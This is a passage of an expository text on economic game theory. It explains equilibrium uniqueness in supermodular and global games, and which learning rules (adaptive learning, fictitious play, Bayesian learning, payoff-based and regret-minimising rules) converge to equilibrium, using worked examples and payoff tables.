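The dominant diagonal condition holds only in the first row, where neither trader searches in equilibrium. In the second row, marginal cost is too low to limit search, so in equilibrium either both traders search as hard as they can or neither searches. The third row has one equilibrium at zero and one positive equilibrium, which fits Kennan's theorem.

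A small change removes the zero equilibrium in the third row. Suppose a trader also gains 0.11 per unit of effort from partners who turn up without searching. Her best response rises from √y to √(y + 0.11), which is concave and positive when y = 0. The only equilibrium effort is then 1.1, because 1.1² = 1.1 + 0.11. Players who start with no effort now move up towards 1.1, through about 0.33, 0.66 and 0.88. With a smaller positive gain, the equilibrium is closer to 1 but still unique.

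This doesn't work in the fourth row, where an extra gain of 0.1 per unit of effort still leaves three equilibria, at efforts of about 0.12, 0.79 and 2.09. Zero effort is no longer an equilibrium, but the best response isn't concave. It rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, so it can cross the line x = y three times.

Without the extra gain, the slope of the best response in the fourth row is 1/2 at efforts of 0 and 2, and 2 at an effort of 1. If both traders start slightly above or below 1, each round of simultaneous best responses takes them further from it. When a smooth best-response curve crosses the line several times, at least one crossing must be an unstable equilibrium like this one. If the slope were below 1 at every crossing, the curve would pass from above the line to below it each time, and it can't do that twice without coming back up in between. *The relationship between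 stability and uniqueness in models* shows that, in general, stability conditions imply uniqueness, and that the two are equivalent when equilibrium strategies are nondecreasing and payoffs are either symmetric or depend only on a player's own strategy and the sum of everyone's.

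## How can private information turn several equilibria into one?

If players receive slightly different signals about the payoffs, a game may be dominance solvable even though it would have several equilibria if everyone knew the payoffs exactly. A player with a very low or very high signal has a dominant strategy. The elimination of dominated strategies then spreads from these extreme signals to the rest. Carlsson and van Damme called such games global games in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993).

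### An investment game

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) presents an example from Carlsson and van Damme in which two players each decide whether to invest. The number t measures how favourable conditions are.

| | Player 2: invest | Player 2: don't invest |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: invest | t, t | t − 1, 0 |
| Player 1: don't invest | 0, t − 1 | 0, 0 |

If both players know t, investing is dominant when t is above 1, and not investing is dominant when t is below 0. When t is between 0 and 1, there are two pure equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does.

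Suppose that neither player knows t. Each sees a private signal x, which equals t plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Before seeing their signals, the players consider every value of t equally likely. No probability distribution over the whole number line has this property, but the players' beliefs about t after seeing their signals are still well defined. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare avoid the problem by making t uniform over a large interval.

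For a player who sees x, the expected value of t is x. She thinks the other player's signal is normally distributed around x with standard deviation √2σ, because the difference between their signals combines two independent errors. Her payoff from investing is t if the other player invests and t − 1 if he doesn't, so her expected payoff is x minus the probability that he doesn't invest.

### Elimination from both ends

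A player with a signal below 0 expects to lose by investing even if the other player is certain to invest, and a player with a signal above 1 expects to gain by investing even if the other player is certain not to. The first round of elimination therefore determines what players do at these signals, but not at signals between 0 and 1.

In the second round, consider a player whose signal is just above 0. She thinks the other player's signal is almost as likely to be below 0 as above it, and he won't invest if it is below. Investing would therefore lose her almost 1/2 on average, even if he invests at every signal above 0. So she doesn't invest either. More generally, if the other player never invests below k, she shouldn't invest below b(k), which is the value of x that solves

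x = Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so the right side is the probability that the other player's signal is below k. The same function gives the bound from above. If he always invests when his signal is above k, she should invest whenever hers is above b(k), even if he never invests below k. The next table shows the first five rounds when σ is 0.1.

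| Rounds completed | Nobody invests below | Everyone invests above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |

Both bounds converge to a number k with b(k) = k. Setting x = k in the equation gives k = Φ(0) = 1/2, so they meet at 1/2. For any σ, a player whose signal is at the cutoff thinks the other player's signal is equally likely to be above or below it. With σ = 0.01, the second round raises the lower bound only to 0.027, but the limit is still 1/2.

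The outcome can be bad for both players. When t is 0.4, each would get 0.4 if both invested. But each invests with only 16% probability when σ is 0.1, and almost never when σ is 0.01.

### Cutoffs and complementarity

A strategy in this game specifies whether a player invests at each signal. One strategy is higher than another if the player invests under it at every signal where she would invest under the other, and possibly at more. If one player switches to a higher strategy, the other player's expected gain from investing does not fall at any signal.

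The best response to a cutoff of k is a cutoff of b(k), which rises with k. The two columns of bounds in the table are therefore the best-response sequences that start from always investing and from never investing, and they lead to the largest and smallest equilibria. Since b has only one fixed point, these two equilibria are the same, except that a player who sees exactly 1/2 can either invest or not. As Morris and Shin point out, the game is then dominance solvable by Milgrom and Roberts's theorem.

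Van Zandt and Vives proved in 2007 that a large class of games with private information have a largest and a smallest equilibrium. They call a player's private information her type, and in both equilibria players with higher types never choose lower actions. The proof makes two main assumptions besides complementarity between actions. A player's gain from a higher action never falls when anyone's type rises, and a player with a higher type believes the other players' types tend to be higher, in the sense of stochastic dominance.

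The proof again starts at the highest profile and moves down by repeatedly taking highest best responses. If the others' actions never fall with their types, a player with a higher type expects higher actions from them, so her own highest best response never falls with her type either. Each profile in the sequence is therefore monotone in type, and so is the limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium, since it also covers the investment game with a known t, which can have several. But it lets us prove uniqueness in a global game by showing that the highest and lowest equilibria, which are both monotone, are the same.

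### Beliefs about beliefs

Even tiny errors in the signals matter. If both players see signals of 0.4 and σ is 0.01, each is almost certain that t is between 0 and 1, where both could invest in equilibrium if t were known. But each is much less certain about what the other believes about their beliefs.

Morris and Shin calculate how these beliefs weaken. In this example, each player is at least 90% sure that t is above 0.2. Each is also at least 90% sure that the other is at least 90% sure of this, and so on for eleven layers. The twelfth layer fails because each layer requires a signal about 0.018 higher than the one before. Smaller errors allow more layers, but never infinitely many. If every layer held with certainty, it would be common knowledge that t was above 0.2, and both players investing could be an equilibrium. Without common knowledge, neither player invests at 0.4, however small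 the errors are.

The argument also requires that players might receive signals that make investing dominant and others that make not investing dominant. If everyone knew that t was between 0.2 and 0.8, always investing and never investing would both be equilibria, whatever the signals.

### Which equilibrium survives

In two-player games with two actions each, Carlsson and van Damme show that elimination selects the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise vanishes. This is the equilibrium where the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger. In the investment game, the product is t² if both invest and (1 − t)² if neither does, so investing is risk-dominant when t is above 1/2. In the game with two technical standards, the products are 4 for the old standard and 9 for the new one, so the new standard is risk-dominant. Here it is also better for both firms.

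Oyama (2024), in *Global Games*, gives a short proof that also works when the players have different payoffs. Let pᵢ(t) be the probability of investment by the other player that makes player i indifferent. With a uniform prior, the distribution of the difference between the two signals doesn't depend on either signal. The probability that player 2's signal is above his cutoff when player 1's is at hers, and the probability that player 1's signal is above her cutoff when player 2's is at his, therefore add up to 1. Both players are indifferent at their cutoffs, and the cutoffs get closer together as the noise vanishes, so their common limit t satisfies p₁(t) + p₂(t) = 1.

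For example, suppose player 2 gets t − 2 instead of t − 1 when he invests alone. Then p₁ = 1 − t and p₂ = 1 − t/2, which add up to 1 when t is 2/3. Player 2's greater risk makes player 1 more cautious too, although her own payoffs haven't changed.

### More players and more actions

*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) extended the uniqueness result to games with any number of players and actions. In the paper's model, t is a single number drawn from a continuous distribution, and each player's signal is t plus a small, bounded error that is independent of t. Oyama lists four assumptions about payoffs.

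- At every t, payoffs have increasing differences in the players' actions.
- When t is low enough, each player's lowest action is dominant, and when t is high enough, her highest action is.
- When t rises, the gain from a higher action rises at least in proportion to both the change in t and the difference between the actions.
- Payoffs are continuous in t.

As the errors shrink to zero, only one strategy profile survives elimination, apart from what players do at the signals where their actions jump. In this profile, players never choose lower actions at higher signals.

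The proof is easiest to see with two actions and a uniform prior. Suppose that elimination leaves a highest profile, in which each player i invests when her signal is above hᵢ, and a lowest profile, in which she invests when it is above lᵢ. Let i be the player with the largest gap, d, between the two cutoffs. Moving from the highest profile to the lowest raises her cutoff by d and every other player's by at most d. Relative to her signal, then, the others' cutoffs are no higher when she is at lᵢ in the lowest profile than when she is at hᵢ in the highest.

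With a uniform prior, she has the same beliefs at both signals about how far the others' signals are from hers. She therefore expects at least as much investment at lᵢ as at hᵢ, and she expects t to be higher by d. If d were positive, she would gain more from investing at lᵢ than at hᵢ. But she is indifferent at both, so d must be zero. The dominant diagonal proof also works by tracking the player whose strategies differ most. With any other continuous prior, the argument holds in the limit as signals become more precise, because the prior is almost flat over the small range of t that remains possible after a signal.

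### Precise public information

Private signals must be precise enough relative to what everyone knows. Suppose both investors also see a public signal y, which equals t plus an error with standard deviation τ. Each player's estimate of t is then a weighted average of her private signal and y. Morris and Shin show that it is an equilibrium for both to invest when their estimates exceed c if

c = Φ(√γ(c − y)), where γ = (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

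The slope of the right side is at most √(γ/(2π)), so there is only one solution if γ is at most 2π, or about 6.28. If γ is larger and y is 1/2, there are three. For example, let τ be 0.2 and y be 1/2. When σ is 0.1, γ is about 3.5 and the only cutoff is 1/2. When σ is 0.2, γ is about 16.7 and the cutoffs are about 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97.

When the public signal is precise, a player at the cutoff no longer thinks the other player is equally likely to be above or below it. At a cutoff of 0.03, her private signal was far worse than the public one, so she thinks the other player's estimate is probably higher than hers and that he will almost certainly invest. At a cutoff of 0.97, she thinks his estimate is probably lower and that he almost certainly won't invest.

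If τ is fixed and σ shrinks, γ falls towards zero, which is consistent with Frankel, Morris and Pauzner's theorem. If σ is fixed and τ shrinks, multiplicity returns. If both shrink, σ must fall to about a quarter of its previous level each time τ halves to keep γ from rising.

Public information can strongly affect behaviour even when the equilibrium is unique. When σ is 0.1, τ is 0.2 and y is 1/2, a fall of 0.01 in y lowers a player's estimate of t as much as a fall of 0.0025 in her private signal. But a player at the cutoff would need a private signal about 0.039 higher to remain willing to invest, because she also expects the bad public news to discourage the other player.

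This effect can persist as both signals become perfectly precise. If σ equals 2τ² and y is 1/3, players in the limit ignore y when they estimate t, but they invest only when t is above about 0.70, because each expects the other's signal to be slightly lower than her own.

In many markets, prices are public signals that depend on the participants' own information. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) cites studies by Atkeson, by Angeletos and Werning, and by Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski in which such prices restore multiple equilibria. Whether a real market has a unique equilibrium may therefore depend on the precision of its public and private information, which is hard to measure.

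### When the form of the noise matters

Even when only one equilibrium survives, it may depend on the distribution of the errors. In a version of the earlier three-player cycle, for example, player 1 watches player 3, player 2 watches player 1, and player 3 watches player 2. Investing yields t if the watched player invests and t − 1 otherwise, and not investing yields 0.

Suppose each player's error takes one of three equally likely values, multiplied by a small number. (A much smaller continuous error can be added to satisfy the theorem's assumptions.)

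- Player 1: −3, −1 or 4.
- Player 2: −2, 0 or 2.
- Player 3: −4, 1 or 3.

Player 1 watches player 3, player 3 watches player 2, and player 2 watches player 1. Each player's errors average zero, but her error is larger than that of the player she watches with probability 5/9. A player whose signal is at a common cutoff therefore thinks that the player she watches is below it with probability 5/9. She is indifferent if the cutoff is 5/9, so 5/9 is the equilibrium cutoff for all three players.

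If players 2 and 3 exchange error distributions, each of these probabilities becomes 4/9, and so does the cutoff. When t is 1/2 and the errors are very small, this exchange changes the outcome from nobody investing to everybody investing. This can't happen with two players, because the corresponding probabilities must add up to 1.

Oyama reproduces a summary by Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann of when the noise distribution can affect which equilibrium survives.

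| Players and actions | Symmetric payoffs | Asymmetric payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, two actions each | No | No |
| Two players, three actions each | No | Yes |
| Two players, four actions each | Yes | Yes |
| Three players, two actions each | No | Yes |
| Three players, three actions each | Yes | Yes |

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner also give conditions under which the noise doesn't affect which equilibrium is selected. They require the game to have a suitable potential function, and the selected equilibrium maximizes it. In the two-player investment game, a potential is 0 if neither player invests, t − 1 if one does and 2t − 1 if both do. When t is above 1/2, it is highest if both invest. The three-player game has no potential when t is between 0 and 1, because best responses can cycle even if the players take turns.

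### Uncertainty about every payoff

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner's theorem assumes that players are uncertain about a single number. *Essays on Information Economics* (Veiel, 2025) studies two-player games in which each player receives a noisy signal of the whole payoff matrix. In these games, several strategy profiles may survive elimination even as the noise vanishes if there are more than two actions.

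Whether private information turns several equilibria into one depends on better-response cycles, in which players take turns switching to any action that raises their payoff and eventually return to the actions they started with. In an example from Veiel, two players each choose one of four actions, ordered a < b < c < d.

| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b | Player 2: c | Player 2: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
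| Player 1: a | 9, 7 | 4, 4 | 3, −1 | −1, −6 |
| Player 1: b | 8, 6 | 7, 7 | 10, 3 | 7, −1 |
| Player 1: c | 4, 8 | 10, 10 | 16, 7 | 14, 4 |
| Player 1: d | 0, 4 | 8, 10 | 15, 15 | 15, 19 |

The game is supermodular, and its pure equilibria are (a, a), (c, b) and (d, d). It also has a better-response cycle from (b, a) through (b, b), (d, b), (d, c), (c, c) and (c, a) back to (b, a). In the second step, player 1 moves past her best response, c, to d, which still raises her payoff from 7 to 8.

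Veiel considers supermodular games in which each player's payoff is strictly quasiconcave in her own action and the noise is symmetric across players and directions. He proves that limit uniqueness holds throughout an open set of such games if and only if none of them has a relevant cycle. A cycle is relevant if it satisfies a version of risk dominance and lies within a set of actions that contains exactly the best responses to beliefs about that set. The cycle in the example is relevant, so uniqueness fails.

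The main theorem of *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (July 2026) is that a two-player, strictly supermodular game has no better-response cycles if both payoff matrices have rank one. A payoff matrix has rank one if the payoff is a function of one player's action multiplied by a function of the other's. In the investment game, for example, a player's payoff is 1 if she invests and 0 if she doesn't, multiplied by t if the other player invests and t − 1 if he doesn't.

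We can write player 1's payoff as f(a₁)g(a₂), where supermodularity lets us take both functions to be increasing. Switching from a₁ to a₁′ changes her payoff by [f(a₁′) − f(a₁)]g(a₂). Whatever her current action, she therefore gains by moving up if g(a₂) is positive and by moving down if it is negative. The same is true of player 2. If both players want to move up, each move strengthens the other's incentive to move up, and neither comes back down. Likewise, if both want to move down, neither comes back up. If one wants to move up and the other down, they continue in those directions unless a move reverses one player's incentive, after which both want to move the same way. So no path can return to its start.

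Combined with Veiel's theorem, this gives limit uniqueness for quasiconcave rank-one games with any number of actions. But the condition is very restrictive. Each player always wants to move as far as possible in one direction, so only her highest and lowest actions can be best responses, unless all her actions give the same expected payoff. The games covered are therefore close to the two-action games that Carlsson and van Damme had already solved.

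The paper also gives an example of a better-response cycle in a supermodular game with three actions per player and rank-two payoffs, so the theorem on cycles doesn't extend to rank two. The example doesn't show that limit uniqueness fails at rank two. Against one of player 2's actions, player 1's three actions give her payoffs of about 0.50, 0.37 and 0.54, so her payoff isn't quasiconcave and Veiel's theorem doesn't apply.

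## Which other learning rules converge?

In a supermodular game with one pure equilibrium, play converges to that equilibrium if players eventually choose only strategies that the others' recent play can justify. Players may use different rules, and it doesn't matter how they form their expectations. This result covers fictitious play in finite games and many kinds of Bayesian learning. Some other rules, including one for players who see only their own payoffs, also converge but need separate proofs. Convergence can fail when players try to influence what the others learn.

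### What makes a process adaptive

Let x(t) be the strategy profile at date t, and let P(T, t) be the set of profiles played from date T until just before t. Milgrom and Roberts call a process adaptive if it meets condition A6: for every date T there is a later date T′ such that, at every date t from T′ onwards,

x(t) ∈ Ū([inf P(T, t), sup P(T, t)]).

The square brackets denote the smallest interval that contains all play since T. For any such interval, Ū is the range of strategies that remain after one round of elimination by players who know that the others will stay inside it. In a supermodular game, this range runs from the lowest best responses to the bottom of the interval up to the highest best responses to the top, so A6 becomes

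L(inf P(T, t)) ≤ x(t) ≤ H(sup P(T, t)).

A6 requires that, for every time T, players eventually stop relying on anything that happened before T. But it sets no limit on the delay between T and T′, so players may ignore a change for years before reacting to it.

Milgrom and Roberts illustrate the condition with three firms that set prices. Suppose firms 2 and 3 recently charged the price pairs (2, 5) and (3, 4). Firm 1 may then choose a best response to any probability distribution over prices from 2 to 3 for firm 2 and from 4 to 5 for firm 3. If its best response is 3 plus an eighth of its rivals' total price, as in the earlier three-firm example, then 3.875 is the best response to both pairs it has seen. But A6 allows any price from 3.75, the best response to (2, 4), to 4, the best response to (3, 5). Firm 1 might reasonably consider these other pairs if it thinks its rivals set their prices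 independently.

### Why every adaptive process converges

Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 8 states that for every k there is a date Tₖ after which play stays between aₖ and bₖ, the bounds that remain after k rounds of elimination. The proof is by induction. The claim is true for k = 0, because a₀ and b₀ are the lowest and highest profiles in the game. Suppose it is true for some k, and apply A6 with T = Tₖ. This gives a date Tₖ₊₁ after which

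aₖ₊₁ = L(aₖ) ≤ L(inf P(Tₖ, t)) ≤ x(t) ≤ H(sup P(Tₖ, t)) ≤ H(bₖ) = bₖ₊₁.

The inner inequalities are A6. The outer ones hold because all play since Tₖ lies between aₖ and bₖ, and because L and H are nondecreasing.

Since the bounds converge to the smallest and largest pure equilibria, play eventually approaches or enters the range between them. If there is only one pure equilibrium, every adaptive process converges to it from any starting point. In a game with finitely many strategies, play reaches that equilibrium and stays there.

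For example, suppose each firm in the two-firm price game responds to a weighted average of its rival's last ten prices, and can change the weights at any time. After the first revision, both prices lie between 3 and 4.5. Ten periods later, the averages include only prices in this range, so both prices lie between 3.75 and 4.125 from then on. The bounds tighten again after every further ten periods.

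Every adaptive process in a supermodular game converges if and only if the game has a single pure equilibrium. If the game has two, players can alternate between them forever, and their play is still adaptive because each choice is a best response to something the others did recently.

### Near-best responses and foresight

Milgrom and Roberts (1991), in *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games*, extended the theory beyond supermodular games. Under their later definition of adaptive learning, each player eventually chooses strategies that are nearly best responses to some belief about what the others will play, and that belief gives almost no probability to strategies the others stopped using long ago. According to the summary in Hurkens (1994), *Learning by Forgetful Players*, players who learn this way end up playing serially undominated strategies.

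Under this definition, every adaptive process in a finite game converges if and only if the game is dominance solvable in the usual sense, which allows lotteries over strategies to dominate. If several profiles survive elimination, players can cycle through all of them forever and still be adaptive, because each surviving strategy is a best response to some belief about the others' surviving strategies, and the others have played all of those recently.

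Even in games that aren't dominance solvable, play that settles on one profile is adaptive if and only if that profile is a pure Nash equilibrium. *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992) proves the "only if" part for finite games. Once play settles, each player eventually becomes almost certain that the others will repeat their strategies, so any player with a better response would switch to it. The "if" part holds because everyone in a Nash equilibrium is already responding optimally to the others' recent play.

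The 1991 paper also considers "sophisticated" learners, who recognize that the others are learning too. Such a player may expect the others to repeat recent play, to respond to it, to respond to those responses, and so on. Suppose both firms in the price game have recently charged between 3 and 4.5. An adaptive firm then charges between 3.75 and 4.125. A firm that expects its rival to adapt this way charges between 3.9375 and 4.03125.

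Sophisticated learners also converge when the equilibrium is unique. If recent play lies between aₖ and bₖ, so do justified responses to it and responses to those responses. A sophisticated player therefore expects play within the same bounds, and her own choice lies between aₖ₊₁ and bₖ₊₁. The theorem allows any mixture of naive and sophisticated players, which partly answers the objection that players in best-response dynamics are too foolish.

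### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player chooses a best response to the observed frequencies of the others' past choices. George Brown proposed it in 1951. Fudenberg and Kreps note that it was originally a way to compute equilibria, or perhaps a model of how players think before a game, and later became a model of learning.

Fictitious play satisfies A6 even though players never forget anything, because the weight on old play shrinks towards zero, and in a finite game a small enough weight can't affect the choice. Suppose firms can charge only whole-number prices, and a firm's rival charged 0 for the first 100 periods and has charged 3, 4 or 5 ever since. Against a price of 0, charging 4 earns 2 less than charging 3, so 4 would have earned 200 less over the first 100 periods. But 4 earns at least 1 more than 3 in every later period, so after at most 201 later periods its total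 is higher and the firm stops charging 3.

Suppose a strategy does worse than some alternative by at least δ against everything the others have played since date T, and does better than that alternative by at most M in each of the T earlier periods. A player using fictitious play no longer chooses the strategy once more than TM/δ further periods have passed. A finite game has only finitely many payoff differences, so δ can't be arbitrarily small.

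With continuous strategies, δ can be arbitrarily small, and fictitious play may violate A6 even when it converges. Suppose firm 2 charges 0 in the first period and a regulator then fixes its price at 4. After t periods, firm 2's average price is 4 − 4/t, and firm 1's response is 4 − 1/t. A6 requires firm 1 eventually to charge exactly 4, the only best response to firm 2's price after the first period. Firm 1 never does, but the profit it loses is only 2/t², which eventually falls below any positive number. The 1991 definition requires only nearly best responses, so it includes this process.

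### Bayesian learning and experiments

Fictitious play is a form of Bayesian learning. Fudenberg and Kreps explain that its forecasts are those of a player who thinks her opponent draws his strategy from the same unknown distribution in every period, and whose initial belief about that distribution is a Dirichlet distribution. For example, suppose a firm starts with a weight of 1 on both the old and the new technical standard, then sees the other firm choose the new one eight times in a row. Its weights are now 1 and 9, so it expects the other firm to choose the new standard with probability 9/10.

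This player wrongly assumes that her opponent isn't learning. Fudenberg and Kreps find it more plausible that she expects him to settle down eventually, an expectation that is correct if play converges.

Not every Bayesian learner is adaptive. Suppose a firm starts out believing that its rival will one day cut its price to 0 for good, with a 1/2 chance of the cut in each period until it happens. If the rival keeps charging 4, the firm always expects an average price of 2 in the next period and charges 3.5 forever. Its beliefs follow Bayes' rule, but they keep giving half the weight to a price that the rival never charges. Bayesian learning satisfies the 1991 condition only if players' initial beliefs allow them to eventually stop giving substantial weight to actions that their rivals don't play.

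Players who experiment also violate A6, because they occasionally choose strategies that nothing in recent play justifies. In an earlier model by Fudenberg and Kreps, which Milgrom and Roberts discuss in a footnote, players experiment infinitely often, but play at all other dates satisfies A6 with probability one. In a finite supermodular game with one pure equilibrium, players therefore eventually choose it at every date except the isolated ones when someone experiments.

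The experiments have to become rare. If a player experiments with probability 1/t in period t, she conducts about 7 experiments on average in the first thousand periods and about 14 in the first million. The number of experiments keeps growing, but the share of periods with experiments approaches zero. If the firms in the price game instead chose a random price between 0 and 6 in a tenth of all periods, each would respond to a rival whose average price was slightly below its usual one, and their usual price would converge to about 3.97 instead of 4.

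Milgrom and Roberts add that the same reasoning can apply to players who don't know the others' payoffs, or even how many others there are. These players try out strategies and choose the one that has done best on average.

Players who rely on forecasts need to observe the others' strategies, but in games with several moves they may see only the moves that were made. A firm that never cuts its price, for example, may not learn how its rival would have reacted. The survey *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009) reports that learning can then settle at outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria.

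### Fictitious play with several equilibria

When a supermodular game has several pure equilibria, Theorem 8 bounds play but doesn't guarantee that it converges. Some learning rules still converge, although not always in a useful sense.

Suppose two firms play a coordination game in which each gets 1 if they choose the same standard and 0 otherwise. Firm 1 starts with a weight of 0.5 on the new standard and 0 on the old one, while firm 2 starts with the opposite weights.

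| Period | Firm 1's weights (old, new) | Firm 2's weights (old, new) | Firm 1 chooses | Firm 2 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | New | Old |
| 2 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | Old | New |
| 3 | 1, 1.5 | 1.5, 1 | New | Old |
| 4 | 2, 1.5 | 1.5, 2 | Old | New |

The pattern continues forever. Each firm uses each standard half the time, so the frequencies converge to the mixed equilibrium. But the firms never choose the same standard, so they always earn 0, whereas the mixed equilibrium would give them 1/2 on average. Because of problems like this, Fudenberg and Kreps argue that converging frequencies aren't enough to show that players have learned a mixed equilibrium, and they require the players' intended strategies to converge.

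Vijay Krishna argued in a 1992 working paper that fictitious play converges in finite games with strategic complementarities and diminishing returns, even if they have several equilibria. Diminishing returns mean that each step up in a player's own strategy adds less to her payoff than the one before. Krishna's proof relied on a particular tie-breaking rule. In 2008, Ulrich Berger published a proof for two-player games that needs no such rule and uses only the ordinal form of complementarity. Both results concern the convergence of frequencies, so they are consistent with the pattern in the table.

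Without complementarity, even the frequencies may not converge. Lloyd Shapley gave the first important example in 1964. In *Preference graphs*, Biggar and Shames (2025) describe it using a graph with an arrow from one profile to another whenever a single player would gain by making that switch. In Shapley's game, every path along the arrows leads to the same cycle of six profiles, and fictitious play repeats this cycle, taking longer each time.

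Some randomness in how players respond can prevent persistent miscoordination. Hurkens studies players who remember only recent play and differ in how they interpret it. If their memory is long enough, play ends up with probability one in a minimal set of strategies that contains all best responses to beliefs that the other players will choose from that set. In the coordination game, each such set contains only one of the two pure equilibria, so the firms eventually settle on a common standard.

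### Fictitious play with random payoffs

In stochastic fictitious play, small random shocks to payoffs make a player's choice uncertain even when her beliefs are fixed. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm proved in 2002 that this process converges in some supermodular games and conjectured a more general result, which Benaïm and Faure proved in *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games* (2012).

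Their method applies to processes of the form

xₙ₊₁ − xₙ = (F(xₙ) + Uₙ₊₁)/(n + 1).

Here xₙ contains the frequencies of past choices, F(xₙ) is the average direction of change, and Uₙ₊₁ is noise with an average of zero. The steps shrink as n grows, so the noise averages out and the process increasingly resembles a solution of the differential equation dx/dt = F(x). Complementarity makes this equation "cooperative", meaning an increase in one variable never reduces the rate at which another grows. Such equations may have unstable equilibria and cycles. Benaïm and Faure prove that the noise pushes the process away from these, so it converges to the set of stable equilibria with probability one.

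Take the earlier coordination game, in which matching on the old standard pays 2 and matching on the new one pays 3. Suppose each firm chooses the new standard with probability 1/(1 + e^(4 − 10q)), where q is the share of past periods in which its rival chose it. The frequencies are in equilibrium when both firms use the new standard about 2%, 33% or 99.7% of the time. The middle equilibrium is unstable, so the firms end up near one of the other two. These only approximate equilibria of the original game, because the shocks sometimes make a firm choose the other standard, but the approximation improves as the shocks get smaller.

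### Players who see only their own payoffs

A player may not know her payoff function or even that she is in a game. *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (Bervoets, Bravo and Faure, 2020) studies a rule that such players can use when their actions are non-negative numbers. In round n, each player has a current action e and does the following:

- She randomly moves up or down by 1/(n + 1), with equal probability, and observes the change in her payoff, Δu.
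- She then returns to e and moves by eΔu in the direction she tried, which means that she moves the opposite way if her payoff fell.

Multiplying by e keeps the steps small when the action is close to zero, so that it doesn't become negative.

All players experiment at the same time, so a player can't tell whether her payoff changed because of her own move or someone else's. Suppose both firms in the price game charge 3 and experiment with changes of 0.1. The table shows how firm 1 adjusts.

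| Firm 1 tries | Firm 2 tries | Change in firm 1's profit | Firm 1's adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 3.1 | +0.59 | +1.77 |
| 3.1 | 2.9 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| 2.9 | 3.1 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| 2.9 | 2.9 | −0.61 | +1.83 |

In the second case, firm 1 lowers its price even though its best response is 3.75. But the four cases are equally likely, and the average adjustment is +0.9. The firms choose their directions independently, so the effects of firm 2's experiments cancel out on average, leaving only the effect of firm 1's own price on its profit.

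Bervoets and colleagues prove that, with strategic complements, the process converges with probability one to a stable Nash equilibrium. They assume that each payoff is smooth and has a single peak in the player's own action, that any two players affect each other's payoffs in the same direction, and that actions don't grow without limit. They know of no earlier convergence proof for a rule based only on payoffs in games with strategic complements.

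The independent experiments are essential. Bervoets and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Huck and others in which Cournot firms keep changing their output in the same direction as long as their profits rise. These firms end up maximizing their joint profit instead of reaching the Nash equilibrium. Something similar could happen in the price game. If both firms started at a price of 4 and raised their prices together to 6, each firm's profit would rise from 32 to 36, and neither would discover that it could earn more by cutting its own price.

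### Learning with private information

When players receive private signals, a strategy specifies an action for every possible signal, but a player sees only one signal in each period. Beggs (2015), in *Learning in Monotone Bayesian Games*, simplifies the problem by assuming that players take higher actions at higher signals. A strategy is then a list of the thresholds at which a player switches actions.

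In one of Beggs's examples, two players each receive a signal t between 0 and 1. Action 0 always gives a payoff of 0, while action 1 gives 3t − 1 if the other player also chooses it and 3t − 2 if not. If the signals are independent and uniform, the equilibrium threshold k, above which a player chooses action 1, satisfies 3k = 1 + k, so k = 1/2.

Players can find this threshold without calculating it. After each period, a player works out which action would have paid more. She raises her threshold if the answer is action 0 and lowers it if the answer is action 1. She adjusts it less if her signal was far from the threshold, because the result is then less informative about which action is better at the threshold. Suppose both thresholds are 0.4. A player with a signal of 0.4 would gain 0.2 from action 1 if the other player also chose it, which happens with probability 0.6, and would lose 0.8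 otherwise. On average she would lose 0.2, so the thresholds tend to rise.

Beggs uses Benaïm and Faure's work to prove convergence to equilibrium in supermodular games with finitely many actions and a concavity property. The proof also requires smooth payoffs and a smooth, positive joint density of signals. The framework includes global games but doesn't require precise signals. Unlike the players in Bervoets and colleagues' model, Beggs's players must observe enough after each period to work out what payoffs their other actions would have earned.

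### Learning rules that limit regret

Computer scientists often judge a learning rule by how much a player could have gained by acting differently. A player's external regret is the most she could have gained on average by playing a single fixed strategy throughout:

maxₐ (1/t) Σₛ [fᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ(s)) − fᵢ(x(s))].

Her swap regret covers more alternatives. It is the most she could have gained by replacing one or more of her strategies, each with a fixed alternative every time she used it. For example, she might replace every 2 with a 1 and leave her other choices unchanged.

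If every player's swap regret vanishes in a finite game, the frequencies of strategy profiles approach the set of correlated equilibria, because in the limit no player could gain by deviating whenever a random device suggested a particular strategy. If a finite supermodular game has only one pure equilibrium, that is also its only correlated equilibrium, so the share of periods in which players choose it approaches one. They may still choose other profiles, but less and less often.

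Vanishing external regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player could gain by committing to a fixed strategy before seeing the device's suggestion. This weaker condition can hold even when players often use strictly dominated strategies. Suppose two players each choose 0, 1 or 2 and receive the following payoffs.

| Own choice | Other chooses 0 | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 2 |
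|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −4 | −3 | 1 |

The game is supermodular because the gain from each step up never falls from left to right. Strategy 1 strictly dominates 2, and once 2 is removed, 0 strictly dominates 1, so the only equilibrium is (0, 0). Suppose the players alternate between (0, 0) and (2, 2). Each averages a payoff of 0.5. Against the same play by the other, always choosing 0 or always choosing 1 would average 0, and always choosing 2 would average −1.5. So neither player has any external regret, even though both use a strictly dominated strategy half the time. They do have swap regret, because each would gain 0.5 on average by replacing every 2 with a 1.

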